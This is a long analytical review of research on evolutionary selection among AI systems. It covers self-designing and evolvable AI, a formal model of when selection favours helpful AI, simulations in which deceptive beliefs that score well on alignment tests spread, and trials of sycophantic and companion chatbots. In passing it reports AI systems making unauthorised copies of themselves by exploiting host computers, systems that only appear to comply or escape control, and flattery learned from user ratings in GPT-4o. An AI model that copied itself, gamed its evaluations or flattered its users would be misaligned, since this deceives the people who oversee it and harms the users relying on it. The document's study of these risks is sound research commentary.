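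But whether a system is useful depends on who is using it. The factory system in the last example could be completely obedient and still make cooling pumps for data centres while frail people went without care. If an investment fund wants its capital to grow as fast as possible, an obedient AI working for it is a growth-maximising AI. Part of Grilo's claim therefore doesn't depend on whether AI will become selfish, because an obedient system pursues whatever aims its owner has.

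Breeders also compete with one another. A kennel that breeds gentle dogs will close if its customers pay only for guard dogs, even if its owner understands why. Hendrycks's account of companies and armies still holds in this form, where selection acts on organisations that use AI as well as on the AI itself. Boudry and Friederich show that the selectors have foresight, but foresight is of limited use to a company that can't afford to act on it. Regulation could change what is profitable, as it did for airlines.

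### AI systems that design their successors

People may also let AI systems do part of the breeding. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a future in which the traits of AI systems depend both on human engineering and on how successfully earlier systems design and propagate their descendants. According to the paper, people would at first keep control by deciding which systems receive computing power, and so which family lines grow.

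Boudry and Friederich think that evolution of this kind would be at least as guided as dog breeding, because an AI system improving itself would plan the changes. They see no reason why a superintelligence would rely on clumsy trial and error. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't defend P1, which requires *human* choice. If AI systems chose their successors with perfect foresight, humans would no longer be the breeders, even though the evolution would no longer be Darwinian.

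A company could reach that point gradually while a manager still signed every release. Suppose an AI system proposes a hundred designs for the next model, writes the tests, ranks the results and shows the manager the best two. The manager has a real choice between those two, but the system has already rejected the other 98. The outcome depends on how well the system's rankings match what a careful person would prefer. A system can judge badly without having aims of its own, as the automated judge did when it graded freelance work too leniently.

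### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich make one large concession to Hendrycks, that natural selection could take over if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and the copies varied and competed for computing time and money. Animals similarly go feral when they escape human control and breed by themselves. Many generations would probably produce AI systems that sought dominance and resisted attempts to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich agree that such systems would gravely endanger human societies, and conclude that people must always control which AI systems reproduce.

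In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the danger may be close. Their paper is about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could also pass on traits acquired during use and improve itself by design, without waiting for helpful mutations to occur by chance. An AI system might also look for code it needs and add it to its own, which Stuff compares with genes passing sideways between organisms.

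The three scientists want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". That would be difficult, because anyone can copy a model that its developer has released for download.

In a commentary in the same journal, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought the paper overstated how near it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. As systems grow more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find in advance. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a one-in-ten chance of revealing the fault, but the system will fail about a thousand times in its first billion tasks in use.

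Müller and colleagues also cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They concede that evolution did not cause this copying. Sustained evolution would need copies that also varied, passed on their differences and survived attempts to delete them. But Boudry and Friederich treated the copying step as firmly under human control, so the findings weaken the claim that AI is fully domesticated.

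One commenter on Boudry's newsletter is reassured that computer viruses have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet, while a security industry has worked constantly to stop them. This record shows that self-copying software can remain a manageable nuisance, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a virus can't study the defences and redesign itself.

Müller and colleagues think governments should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because the collapse of society would be irreversible. They cite the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. But the principle refers to "cost-effective measures", so it doesn't settle how much a society should give up to reduce an unknown risk. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague to base governance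 on. They propose measurable thresholds and an assessment of the whole system around a model, so that regulators can tell when it can evolve well enough to need special controls.

### The needs of machine parts

Ellen's own argument against P1 goes beyond competition between AI models. He calls it substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material the machines are made of. The argument begins with AI that no longer needs people, because machines mine the ores, run the factories and replace their own parts. Those parts vary, and so do their effects on the surroundings. When an effect helps a kind of part last longer or multiply, that kind becomes more common, even if no designer intended it. Over time, the machinery makes its surroundings more suitable for machines. Oxygen and moisture, for example, keep people alive but corrode metal. Ellen concludes that people would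 eventually die out.

He thinks a well-meaning AI would not prevent this, because it would have to detect and correct the effects of a vast number of parts on a world too complicated to model. Its own control system would also be made of parts subject to the same selection.

Critics can challenge the starting point, since no AI maintains itself today. Heylighen notes that a data centre's staff and equipment keep the AI supplied with power, without which it would stop. This objection would no longer hold under full automation, because machines would do all paid work, including running power stations and data centres.

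Ellen's argument also requires variation, which may not occur. Computers copy designs almost perfectly, and factories reject parts that don't match the specification. If the variation came from deliberate redesign instead, the designer, human or AI, would foresee at least part of the result, and Boudry and Friederich's point about foresight would apply.

The largest gap in the argument is in its support for the claim that control must fail. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the weather, because it measures the room's temperature and corrects it. A control system for the Earth might similarly monitor the air, water and temperatures that people need without tracking every machine part. Ellen would have to show that such corrections eventually fail however much effort goes into them, and the world's complexity alone doesn't establish that. The argument as it stands also doesn't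 establish how fast the change would happen. If it took thousands of years, people would have plenty of time to respond, but they couldn't use it if they had given up control of the factories in the first century.

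## A model of when selection favours AI that helps people

Cowen wanted a formal model in which people copy the AI systems that please them. Lo and Zhao, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, circulated a draft of one in November 2026. In their model, helping people slows an AI system's growth in ordinary times, but selection can still favour helpfulness because people may rescue a helpful system when something goes wrong. The outcome depends heavily on how accurately people identify the systems that help them and how well AI can recover without people.

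### Lineages, shocks and human help

The unit that multiplies is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. Instances that follow the same inherited policy, such as the copies of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. An instance's offspring are the instances that continue from it in the next cycle.

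In each cycle, an instance takes one of two actions. A self-directed instance spends everything it earns on more copies. An aligned instance gives up a fraction c of its earnings to provide people with a service, such as public-health work. Lo and Zhao use "alignment" to mean only this behaviour, though AI researchers often use it for an AI system's goals. Each lineage passes on its aligned share f, the fraction of its instances that take the aligned action.

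Most cycles are normal, but with probability p a shock hits every instance in a lineage together. The cause might be a flaw in the shared model, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematics problem in September 2026, and a fault in their shared software could have stopped them all.

After a shock, each instance has h_A offspring without human help. An instance that people choose to restore has a further h_H. In normal cycles, an instance has m offspring if it is self-directed and gets no help. People may also reward an instance with money, data or hardware worth a fraction B of m.

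People make mistakes about which instances to help. Targeting accuracy, s, is the probability that they help an aligned instance, and they help a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At s = 0.5 they might as well toss a coin, and at s = 1 they never err. The difference between the two probabilities is r = 2s − 1, so an accuracy of 0.9 gives r = 0.8. Average offspring are then:

| | After a shock | In a normal cycle |
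|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | s·h_H + h_A | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s)·h_H + h_A | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

### Why a mixture can grow fastest

Growth compounds, so one very bad cycle can undo several good ones. A lineage's size after many generations is its starting size multiplied by the growth factor of each cycle. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, and over a long enough time the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of growth outnumbers all the others. For a lineage with aligned share f, this quantity is:

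I(f) = p · log(average offspring after a shock) + (1 − p) · log(average offspring in a normal cycle)

Suppose one cycle in ten brings a shock (p = 0.1) and helping people costs a fifth of earnings (c = 0.2). People target with an accuracy of 0.9 and give no rewards in normal cycles. Human restoration capacity h_H is 1, autonomous capacity h_A is 0.1, and m is 1.5. The table compares three lineages over ten cycles, including one with a shock.

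| Aligned share | Offspring after a shock | Offspring in a normal cycle | Average offspring per cycle | Growth over ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 7.7-fold |
| 0.275 | 0.42 | 1.42 | 1.32 | 9.7-fold |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 5.2-fold |

The fully self-directed lineage has the most offspring in an average cycle, but the mixed lineage grows faster because it loses less in shocks. After a hundred cycles, including ten shocks, the mixed lineage would be about ten times as large as a fully self-directed lineage that started at the same size.

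At the best share, a little more alignment gains as much in shocks as it loses in normal cycles:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8f) = 0.9 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.2f)

The solution is f = 0.275. The value of m cancels out, so it affects how fast a lineage grows but not which mixture grows fastest.

### The theorem and its three terms

Lo and Zhao solve the same problem for any values in their Theorem 1, provided that people can restore at least some instances (h_H above zero). If s = 0.5, the best aligned share f* is 0. If s is higher and rB is at least c, f* is 1. In the remaining case, where s is above 0.5 but rB is below c:

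f* = hedge − leakage − substitution

hedge = p(1 + (1 − s)B) / (c − rB)

leakage = (1 − p)(1 − s) / r

substitution = (1 − p)(h_A/h_H) / r

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

The hedge is the value of alignment as insurance against a shock. It rises with the risk of a shock and falls as the lineage gives up more, on net, to help people. Leakage occurs when people restore self-directed instances by mistake, because those instances benefit from the insurance without helping people. Substitution comes from the lineage's own ability to recover, which makes human help less valuable.

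In the example, the hedge is 0.5 and the other two terms are 0.1125 each, which leaves 0.275. If autonomous capacity rises to 0.4 of human capacity, substitution grows to 0.45 and the total falls below zero, so selection favours no alignment at all. Without rewards, alignment disappears once h_A/h_H reaches:

h_max = rp / ((1 − p)c) − (1 − s)

Here that threshold is about 0.34, and perfect targeting would raise it only to about 0.56. At that point, human help would still be worth more to the lineage than its own repairs, but no longer worth what the lineage must give up to earn it. With autonomous capacity back at a tenth of human capacity, people must also target with an accuracy above 0.78 to get any alignment.

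In a normal cycle, an aligned instance gives up c but expects to receive rB more in rewards than a self-directed one. Once rB is at least c, alignment is no disadvantage in normal cycles and still an advantage in shocks, so selection favours full alignment however rare shocks are. In the example, this requires B to be at least 0.25. But insurance against shocks also favours alignment, so with the example's shocks f* reaches 1 when B is only about 0.15.

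This part of the theorem is close to Grilo's argument that helpful AI will earn its makers more. It also shows how much that argument depends on accuracy. If people's targeting had an accuracy of 0.6, r would be 0.2, and a reward would have to equal everything an instance normally earns just to cover a cost of one-fifth of those earnings.

### Benefits that everyone shares

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them. Lo and Zhao show that dependence isn't enough. Suppose one AI lineage helps to cure a disease, and the healthier engineers then repair every lineage's data centres. Its rivals gain just as much without giving up any earnings to help, so they grow faster. A benefit that all lineages share, however large, cannot favour the lineage that provides it. Selection favours helpful systems only if people treat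 them better than unhelpful ones.

Checking which systems are helpful takes time and money, and the resulting alignment may also benefit people who never check. Lo and Zhao therefore divide people into those who carefully target their help and those who help at random. If everyone benefits equally, targeting is a public good, and the careful people's share of the population falls to zero because they spend time and money that the others save.

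If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, the outcome can depend on how many of them there are at the start. Below a critical number, too little AI is aligned for checking to be worth the effort, so more people stop checking, while above that number checking is worthwhile and spreads. In the worked example, where careful people have an accuracy of 0.9, selection favours no alignment once more than about 29% of people help at random.

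Lo and Zhao treat the habit of checking as inherited and assume that people who check have fewer descendants. The habit would then take many human generations to decline, whereas AI could change within a few years. But free-riding doesn't require inheritance, because a busy customer can skip the safety reports today and trust that somebody else has read them. The usual remedy is to pay for checking jointly, through a consumer association or a public regulator. Lo and Zhao leave such institutions out of their model and acknowledge that including them could change the result. P2, the premise that people choose what benefits them, may therefore depend on P6, the premise about politics.

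### AI that recovers by itself

A lineage could also spend part of its earnings on its own recovery, through backup power or repair robots. Lo and Zhao compare this with spending on people. In the example, alignment costs 0.2 of an instance's earnings and brings 0.8 extra offspring in a shock, which is four per unit of earnings. If self-repair brings fewer than four per unit and the lineage has no other means of recovery, selection favours an aligned share of about 0.39 and no self-repair. If self-repair brings more than four, the aligned share drops straight to zero. A modest improvement in self-repair technology could therefore end alignment, even if people judged AI as carefully as before.

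Autonomy can also grow without better technology. If a fixed number of human engineers must look after more and more AI instances, each instance gets less help. In the example, alignment disappears when the AI population reaches about 3.4 times its original size. Shocks may shrink the population and bring alignment back for a while. But if AI can keep growing without human help, the loss eventually becomes permanent.

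How strongly this applies depends on the kind of help. An electrician can repair only one data centre at a time, but a software patch can restore a million copies as easily as one. Lo and Zhao assume that help is scarce, like the electrician's, when they study dilution. In a later part of the paper, they assume that everyone can use it at once. They don't model the dilution of rewards. Rewards from people would presumably shrink as a fraction of AI earnings if AI systems did more and more business with one another.

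### How much alignment people need

Even when selection favours some alignment, people may still die out. In the model, the human population grows at a rate of its own, plus the effect of AI:

human growth = g + E × (f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm)

Here g is growth without AI, and E measures people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of instances per person. "Benefit" and "harm" are the effects of aligned and self-directed activity. If exposure can rise without limit, g eventually stops mattering, and people survive in the long run only if f is above:

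f_req = harm / (benefit + harm)

This result applies when AI can outgrow people without their help, as in the example, where an unaided lineage would still grow almost fourfold over ten cycles. If an aligned action does three times as much good as a self-directed action does harm, f_req is 0.25, so the share of 0.275 is just enough. If the good and harm are equal, f_req is 0.5. Restoration alone could not achieve this share, because without rewards f* can never exceed p/c, which is also 0.5.

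Lo and Zhao then let the number of people determine how much help they can give. When the human population grows, alignment becomes more worthwhile, which helps people further, and decline has the opposite effect. They simulated 1,000 sequences of shocks from identical starting conditions. In 52% of them, alignment reached the required level within ten human generations. In one favourable case, five shocks hit AI in the first human generation, which gave the human population longer to grow before AI became abundant than in an unfavourable case with only one shock in that generation.

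In this version of the model, AI can't drive people to extinction if it can't recover from shocks at all without them. As the human population falls, fewer people are left to repair AI, so the next shocks shrink the AI population too. Full automation would remove this protection.

When people evaluate AI imperfectly, stricter human control can favour systems that only appear to comply or that escape control, so direct control cannot reliably replace these incentives.

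### Testing the assumptions

Many AI systems fit neither of the two actions. A tutor that earns more because it teaches well resembles an aligned instance with a large reward. But the model has no category for a system that is partly aligned and partly harmful, such as one that delights its buyer while harming the buyer's neighbours. It therefore leaves out externalities, one of the main reasons to doubt that markets reward systems that benefit people.

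The hedge also requires instances of a lineage to act independently, so that some help people while others don't. Copies of one model may well behave alike. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which all instances take the same action in each cycle. A mixture then offers no protection, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example it would favour none, because a fully aligned lineage would grow faster than an unaligned one only if autonomous capacity were below about 2% of human capacity. When instances act independently, selection favours some alignment if autonomous capacity is below 34% of human capacity.

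The model sets human growth by a formula and has no wages, prices or owners, so it cannot show whether people would still have anything to reward AI with after losing their jobs. That question belongs to P4, and Korinek's result about who owns the land addresses it. Population is also a poor measure of welfare, since families in rich countries have become smaller as their lives have improved.

Nobody has estimated the parameters from data. No record exists of shocks that wiped out all of a lineage's unrestored instances, so p is largely a guess. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they chose for illustration, assuming no rewards and no autonomous recovery. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of them. The figure rose to 36.4% when people gave rewards worth a fifth of normal earnings. Without rewards, it reached 99.7% when shocks were frequent, targeting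 was accurate, alignment carried only a small penalty and the required share was low. These percentages describe the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of survival, but they suggest that regular payment for good service could matter more than the prospect of rescue after a disaster.

The length of a generation also affects the answer, because p and c are both measured per generation. If developers halve that length, the chance of a shock in each generation falls from 10% to about 5%. If alignment still costs a fifth of earnings in every generation, the aligned share in the example drops from 0.275 to about 0.02. If the cost per generation instead falls roughly in proportion, the share stays near 0.25. Anyone applying the model to a real company would first have to decide which of these cases describes it.

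Selection may also take a very long time to reach f*. Simulations that began with a mostly aligned population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close, which is 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year. Developers can redesign their models much faster, so their choices might matter more than selection among existing lineages.

AI systems produced some of the paper's derivations and early drafts, which Lo and Zhao reviewed and edited. The proof of the main theorem is short enough to check by hand. The theorem's weaknesses as a forecast come from its assumptions, and Lo and Zhao call the thresholds theoretical conditions.

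### What people reward, AI learns

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a different choice, in which an agent can either complete its task or obey a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards completing the task 80% of the time. A lineage that always completes the task dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80% of copies complete the task and 20% obey the rule, although each copy is then rewarded only 68% of the time.

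This matching depends on shared risk. If each copy had its own customer, and the customers judged independently, always completing the task would be best. When the risk is shared half the time, completing it in 88% of cases is best.

Both papers treat variety among copies as insurance, but they differ on what selection favours when people judge badly. In the first, people who judge inaccurately don't get aligned AI, while in the second, selection reproduces whatever people reward, including their mistakes. If customers reward flattery in three cases out of ten and honesty in seven, three copies in ten will end up flattering them. Brennan and colleagues accept that what the environment rewards may not be what people ought to value.

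The model also includes an agent that weighs its task against a rule at a fixed rate. If the task has any weight, the chance that the agent breaks the rule approaches 100% as the task becomes more valuable, even where people never reward breaking it. An AI system that traded human benefit against output at a fixed rate would similarly sacrifice human benefit once enough output was at stake. An agent that learns from how often people reward each action avoids this problem because it doesn't take the task's value into account.

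An agent can lose what it has learned, however. Suppose people have rewarded obedience to a rule 100 times in a row, and developers then train the agent in a setting that rewards only completed tasks. It takes about 100 further cases before most copies break the rule. But an evaluator who checks one copy in each case will more likely than not have seen a violation after only 12. After 1,000 cases of obedience, these figures are 1,000 and 37. An agent that gives more weight to recent experience can change much sooner. In one example, seven cases reversed its habits, however long people had trained it.

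Brennan and colleagues tested some of this on small neural networks. A network that predicted which action people would reward, and kept retraining on its whole history, came close to matching their choices. Networks that learned by repeating rewarded actions moved towards always taking the more popular one. This is a problem for both papers, because a lineage trained this way would lack the mixture that protects it. However, the networks were far simpler than a modern chatbot, so commercial systems may behave differently.

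### Selection through alignment tests

Developers often judge a model by its score on a test, which may not reflect what the model does in use. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gives each simulated model a set of beliefs. Each belief has one value for how well it scores on an alignment test and another for how much good it does in the world. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants. Beliefs that score well but do harm count as deceptive.

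The correlation between score and true value plays much the same role as targeting accuracy. Deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% of all beliefs to about 35% when there was no correlation, and disappeared when the correlation was perfect. Selecting more aggressively for high scores barely changed how much good the models did, so it did not make up for a poor test. The results showed no sharp threshold like the one in Lo and Zhao's model, perhaps because helpful beliefs did not in themselves put a model at a disadvantage.

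In a version with separate clusters of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs, 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster. By the end, 32% of beliefs were deceptive. The actual rise was smaller, because the 10% leaves out beliefs from the neutral cluster that also scored well while doing harm.

Eicher then tried several remedies in the simulation. An evaluator that steadily improved cut deception, but it lowered the models' test scores, and its effect on true value was too uncertain to count as a clear gain. Tests that adapted to target common deceptive beliefs made true value slightly worse. Only a combination of better evaluators, adaptive tests and random changes in the models reduced deception and raised true value without lowering scores. Eicher also concludes that the combination improved scores, but the paper's results show no significant change. Eicher didn't test the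 remedies in pairs, so it's unclear whether all three are necessary.

A model may score lower on a better test simply because the test is harder to game, so it doesn't follow that losing test scores is economically destructive, as Eicher claims. But if customers and investors keep rewarding high scores, a developer could lose money by adopting the better test before its rivals.

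## Do people choose the AI that is good for them?

Lo and Zhao's model depends on how accurately people favour the AI systems that help them, and experiments with chatbots give some idea of this accuracy. In the most useful experiments, researchers assign people to AI systems that behave differently, ask them how much they like their system, and check how they are doing some weeks later. If P2 is true and people choose what benefits them, the systems they like best should also leave them best off.

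### Two ways to choose badly

People sometimes choose badly because they can't judge the quality of what they're buying. A buyer can judge the colour of a shirt before she buys it, and a restaurant meal once she has eaten it. Economists call something a credence good if she can't judge it even after using it. For example, a driver whose mechanic has replaced the gearbox knows that the car runs, but not whether a ten-dollar part would have fixed it. Advice is often a credence good too. A man who follows a chatbot's advice not to apologise to his brother never finds out how his brother would have responded to an apology.

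People can also judge a product correctly and still want something in the moment that they wouldn't endorse later. A woman still talking to a chatbot at two in the morning may have known since midnight that she would regret it. More information wouldn't help her much, but a timer that closed the app might. The timer wouldn't help the man with the brother, who needs somebody to check the advice.

### Wanting one more message

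Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of the woman's problem. They designed it with social media in mind, but it can also apply to a chatbot, with replies in place of posts and videos.

The model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's real ones. After each item, system 1 carries on automatically with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. System 2 can leave only when system 1 lets go. System 2's own interest survives each item with probability q. While that interest lasts, an item is worth v on average, and it costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once the interest has gone, each further item is worth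 nothing and still costs W. On average:

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that system 2 wants and the second covers the items that follow. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and does not open it if the net benefit would be negative.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. With these invented numbers, rounded results are:

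| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measures only session length can't distinguish content that gives users a benefit of 7 from content that gives them a benefit of 1. If it responds to longer sessions by making the content even harder to put down, sessions keep lengthening until users abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only this moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. The company in their model wants to make people happy, but it wrongly assumes that whatever people choose to do is what they want.

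Moreish content isn't always bad, because things that are hard to put down are often more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.4 for each unit of p, the net benefit climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero only when p reaches about 0.9.

In the model, a person who can predict what a session will do to her won't open an app that harms her on balance. The model has only one platform, so it doesn't show whether she would leave for a rival that offered her more. It also leaves out the way addictive substances change what their users want next time, which could matter a good deal for AI companions.

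### Flattery

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic when it excessively agrees with or flatters its users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder highlighted one case, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The person who gave the top answer explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable.

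Cheng and colleagues then tested how flattery affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In a third experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be either supportive or critical.

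| Effect of flattery (seven-point scales) | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | up 1.5 to 2.0 points | up 1.0 points |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | down 1.0 to 1.5 points | down 0.5 points |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Even so, participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back for similar advice.

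Participants also often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people praised the flattering and the critical chatbot for objectivity about equally often. One would expect this with a credence good, since participants could tell whether a reply pleased them but not whether it was impartial. When they were told that a reply came from an AI, they thought less of it, but it influenced them just as much.

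The experiments have two weaknesses as evidence against P2. First, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so participants may have been avoiding condemnation more than seeking flattery. Second, nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so the live experiment shows that flattery changed people's judgement, but not that it made their judgement worse. The imagined disputes do suggest that flattery made judgement worse, if one accepts the verdict of Reddit's readers.

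*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the first weakness by adding a neutral chatbot that set out several points of view. The study assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times in three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The flattering chatbot's users didn't spend less time with others. They seem to have been less satisfied because they compared other people with the chatbot, which they now felt understood them almost as well as the people in their lives did.

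That is a small effect on one of many measures, and the researchers had listed it in advance as exploratory. The flattering AI made no difference to how good or bad people felt in general. The trial suggests that it did the average user modest harm over three weeks and brought no lasting benefit, though people enjoyed the conversations.

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 500 other people to try all three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and pick the one they would like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the flatterer. They mostly said that it understood them best or, compared with the challenger, that it was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

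Only 45.4% of people chose a chatbot that didn't flatter them, when two of the three chatbots were of that kind and random choice would have produced 67%. In Lo and Zhao's terms, people supported the more helpful systems less often than they would have by chance, which is too rarely for selection to favour helpfulness at all. Three short exchanges about a personal problem are limited evidence of how accurately people choose, and a neutral chatbot isn't always more helpful. Even so, a company that used this test to decide which chatbot to release would have released the flattering one.

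### Companionship

Flattery is one feature of AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied other features in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They directly altered the internal activity of an open model from Meta to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, personal disclosures and claims to have feelings. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, to talk with for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks about either personal matters or government policy.

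On scales from 0 to 100, the warm versions differed from the cold ones as follows:

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 points higher |
| How helpful it was | no clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |

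The researchers detected no improvement in people's lives from any of this. They combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being into one emotional health score. The warm and cold groups had the same score at the end, with a margin of error of only a twentieth of the usual spread between people. The groups also had no clear difference in a score for loneliness and social contact.

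Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on addiction, where people can come to want a thing more while liking it less. Over the four weeks, users found the warm chatbots less engaging and felt less understood by them, but became sadder about parting with them. About 23% of all participants showed this pattern of rising attachment and falling enjoyment. Warmth accounts for only a small part of that figure. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. When the warm version also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

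Kleinberg and colleagues left this kind of change out of their model. Perrier raised this problem about companions that reshape their users' wishes. However, the trial measured people's intentions, not whether they went on to use companions.

People assigned to talk with the chatbot about personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. They were no worse off than a separate group that had used the chatbot only once, while the policy group was somewhat better off than that group. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that intimate conversations took up time that people could have spent on something better, though they didn't randomly assign people between the one-off and month-long groups.

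*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of similar length with ChatGPT, run by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They asked 981 people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was assigned to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent on the chatbot. People who used either voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed, but this advantage faded with heavy use.

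People usually cite this trial for its finding that heavier users were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. Fang and colleagues couldn't assign how long people talked, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised less over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

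*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared participants asked to chat with the companion app Replika every day with others asked to play New York Times word games. The trial had 183 participants and lasted 21 days, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

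The most negative results come from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a longer study without random assignment. It surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had stayed heavily engaged reported lower well-being, after adjusting for their well-being at the start. The link was explained mainly by heavy users spending less time with other people in person. But the researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and final well-being in the same follow-up survey, so a bad year could have reduced people's contact with friends and led them to use the chatbot more.

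The randomised trials of 2025 and 2026 therefore agree with each other more than the headlines about them suggest. A few weeks of moderate use did the average adult little measurable good or harm, whichever version they used, though people still clearly preferred some versions. For P2, this means that the choice of version made almost no difference to measured welfare in these trials. The trials can't rule out large effects on a few vulnerable people, on teenagers, or over years.

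The evidence for short-term relief of symptoms is stronger for chatbots that deliver a set course of therapy than for companions, according to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*. Some of it is still weak. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 116 people with some depression or anxiety reported slightly better well-being after two weeks, but their loneliness did not change significantly. That pilot had no comparison group, and people who sign up when they feel low often feel better two weeks later anyway.

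### The case of GPT-4o

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 was a large test of whether users select what is good for them. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users in small trials had liked the new version, and OpenAI relied on their response even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Within days of the release, users were posting conversations in which the model praised absurd business plans and applauded people for stopping their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the model's restraints on flattery.

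Withdrawing the update removed an extreme case of flattery, but ordinary flattery remained. When Cheng and colleagues compared the leading models, they tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update.

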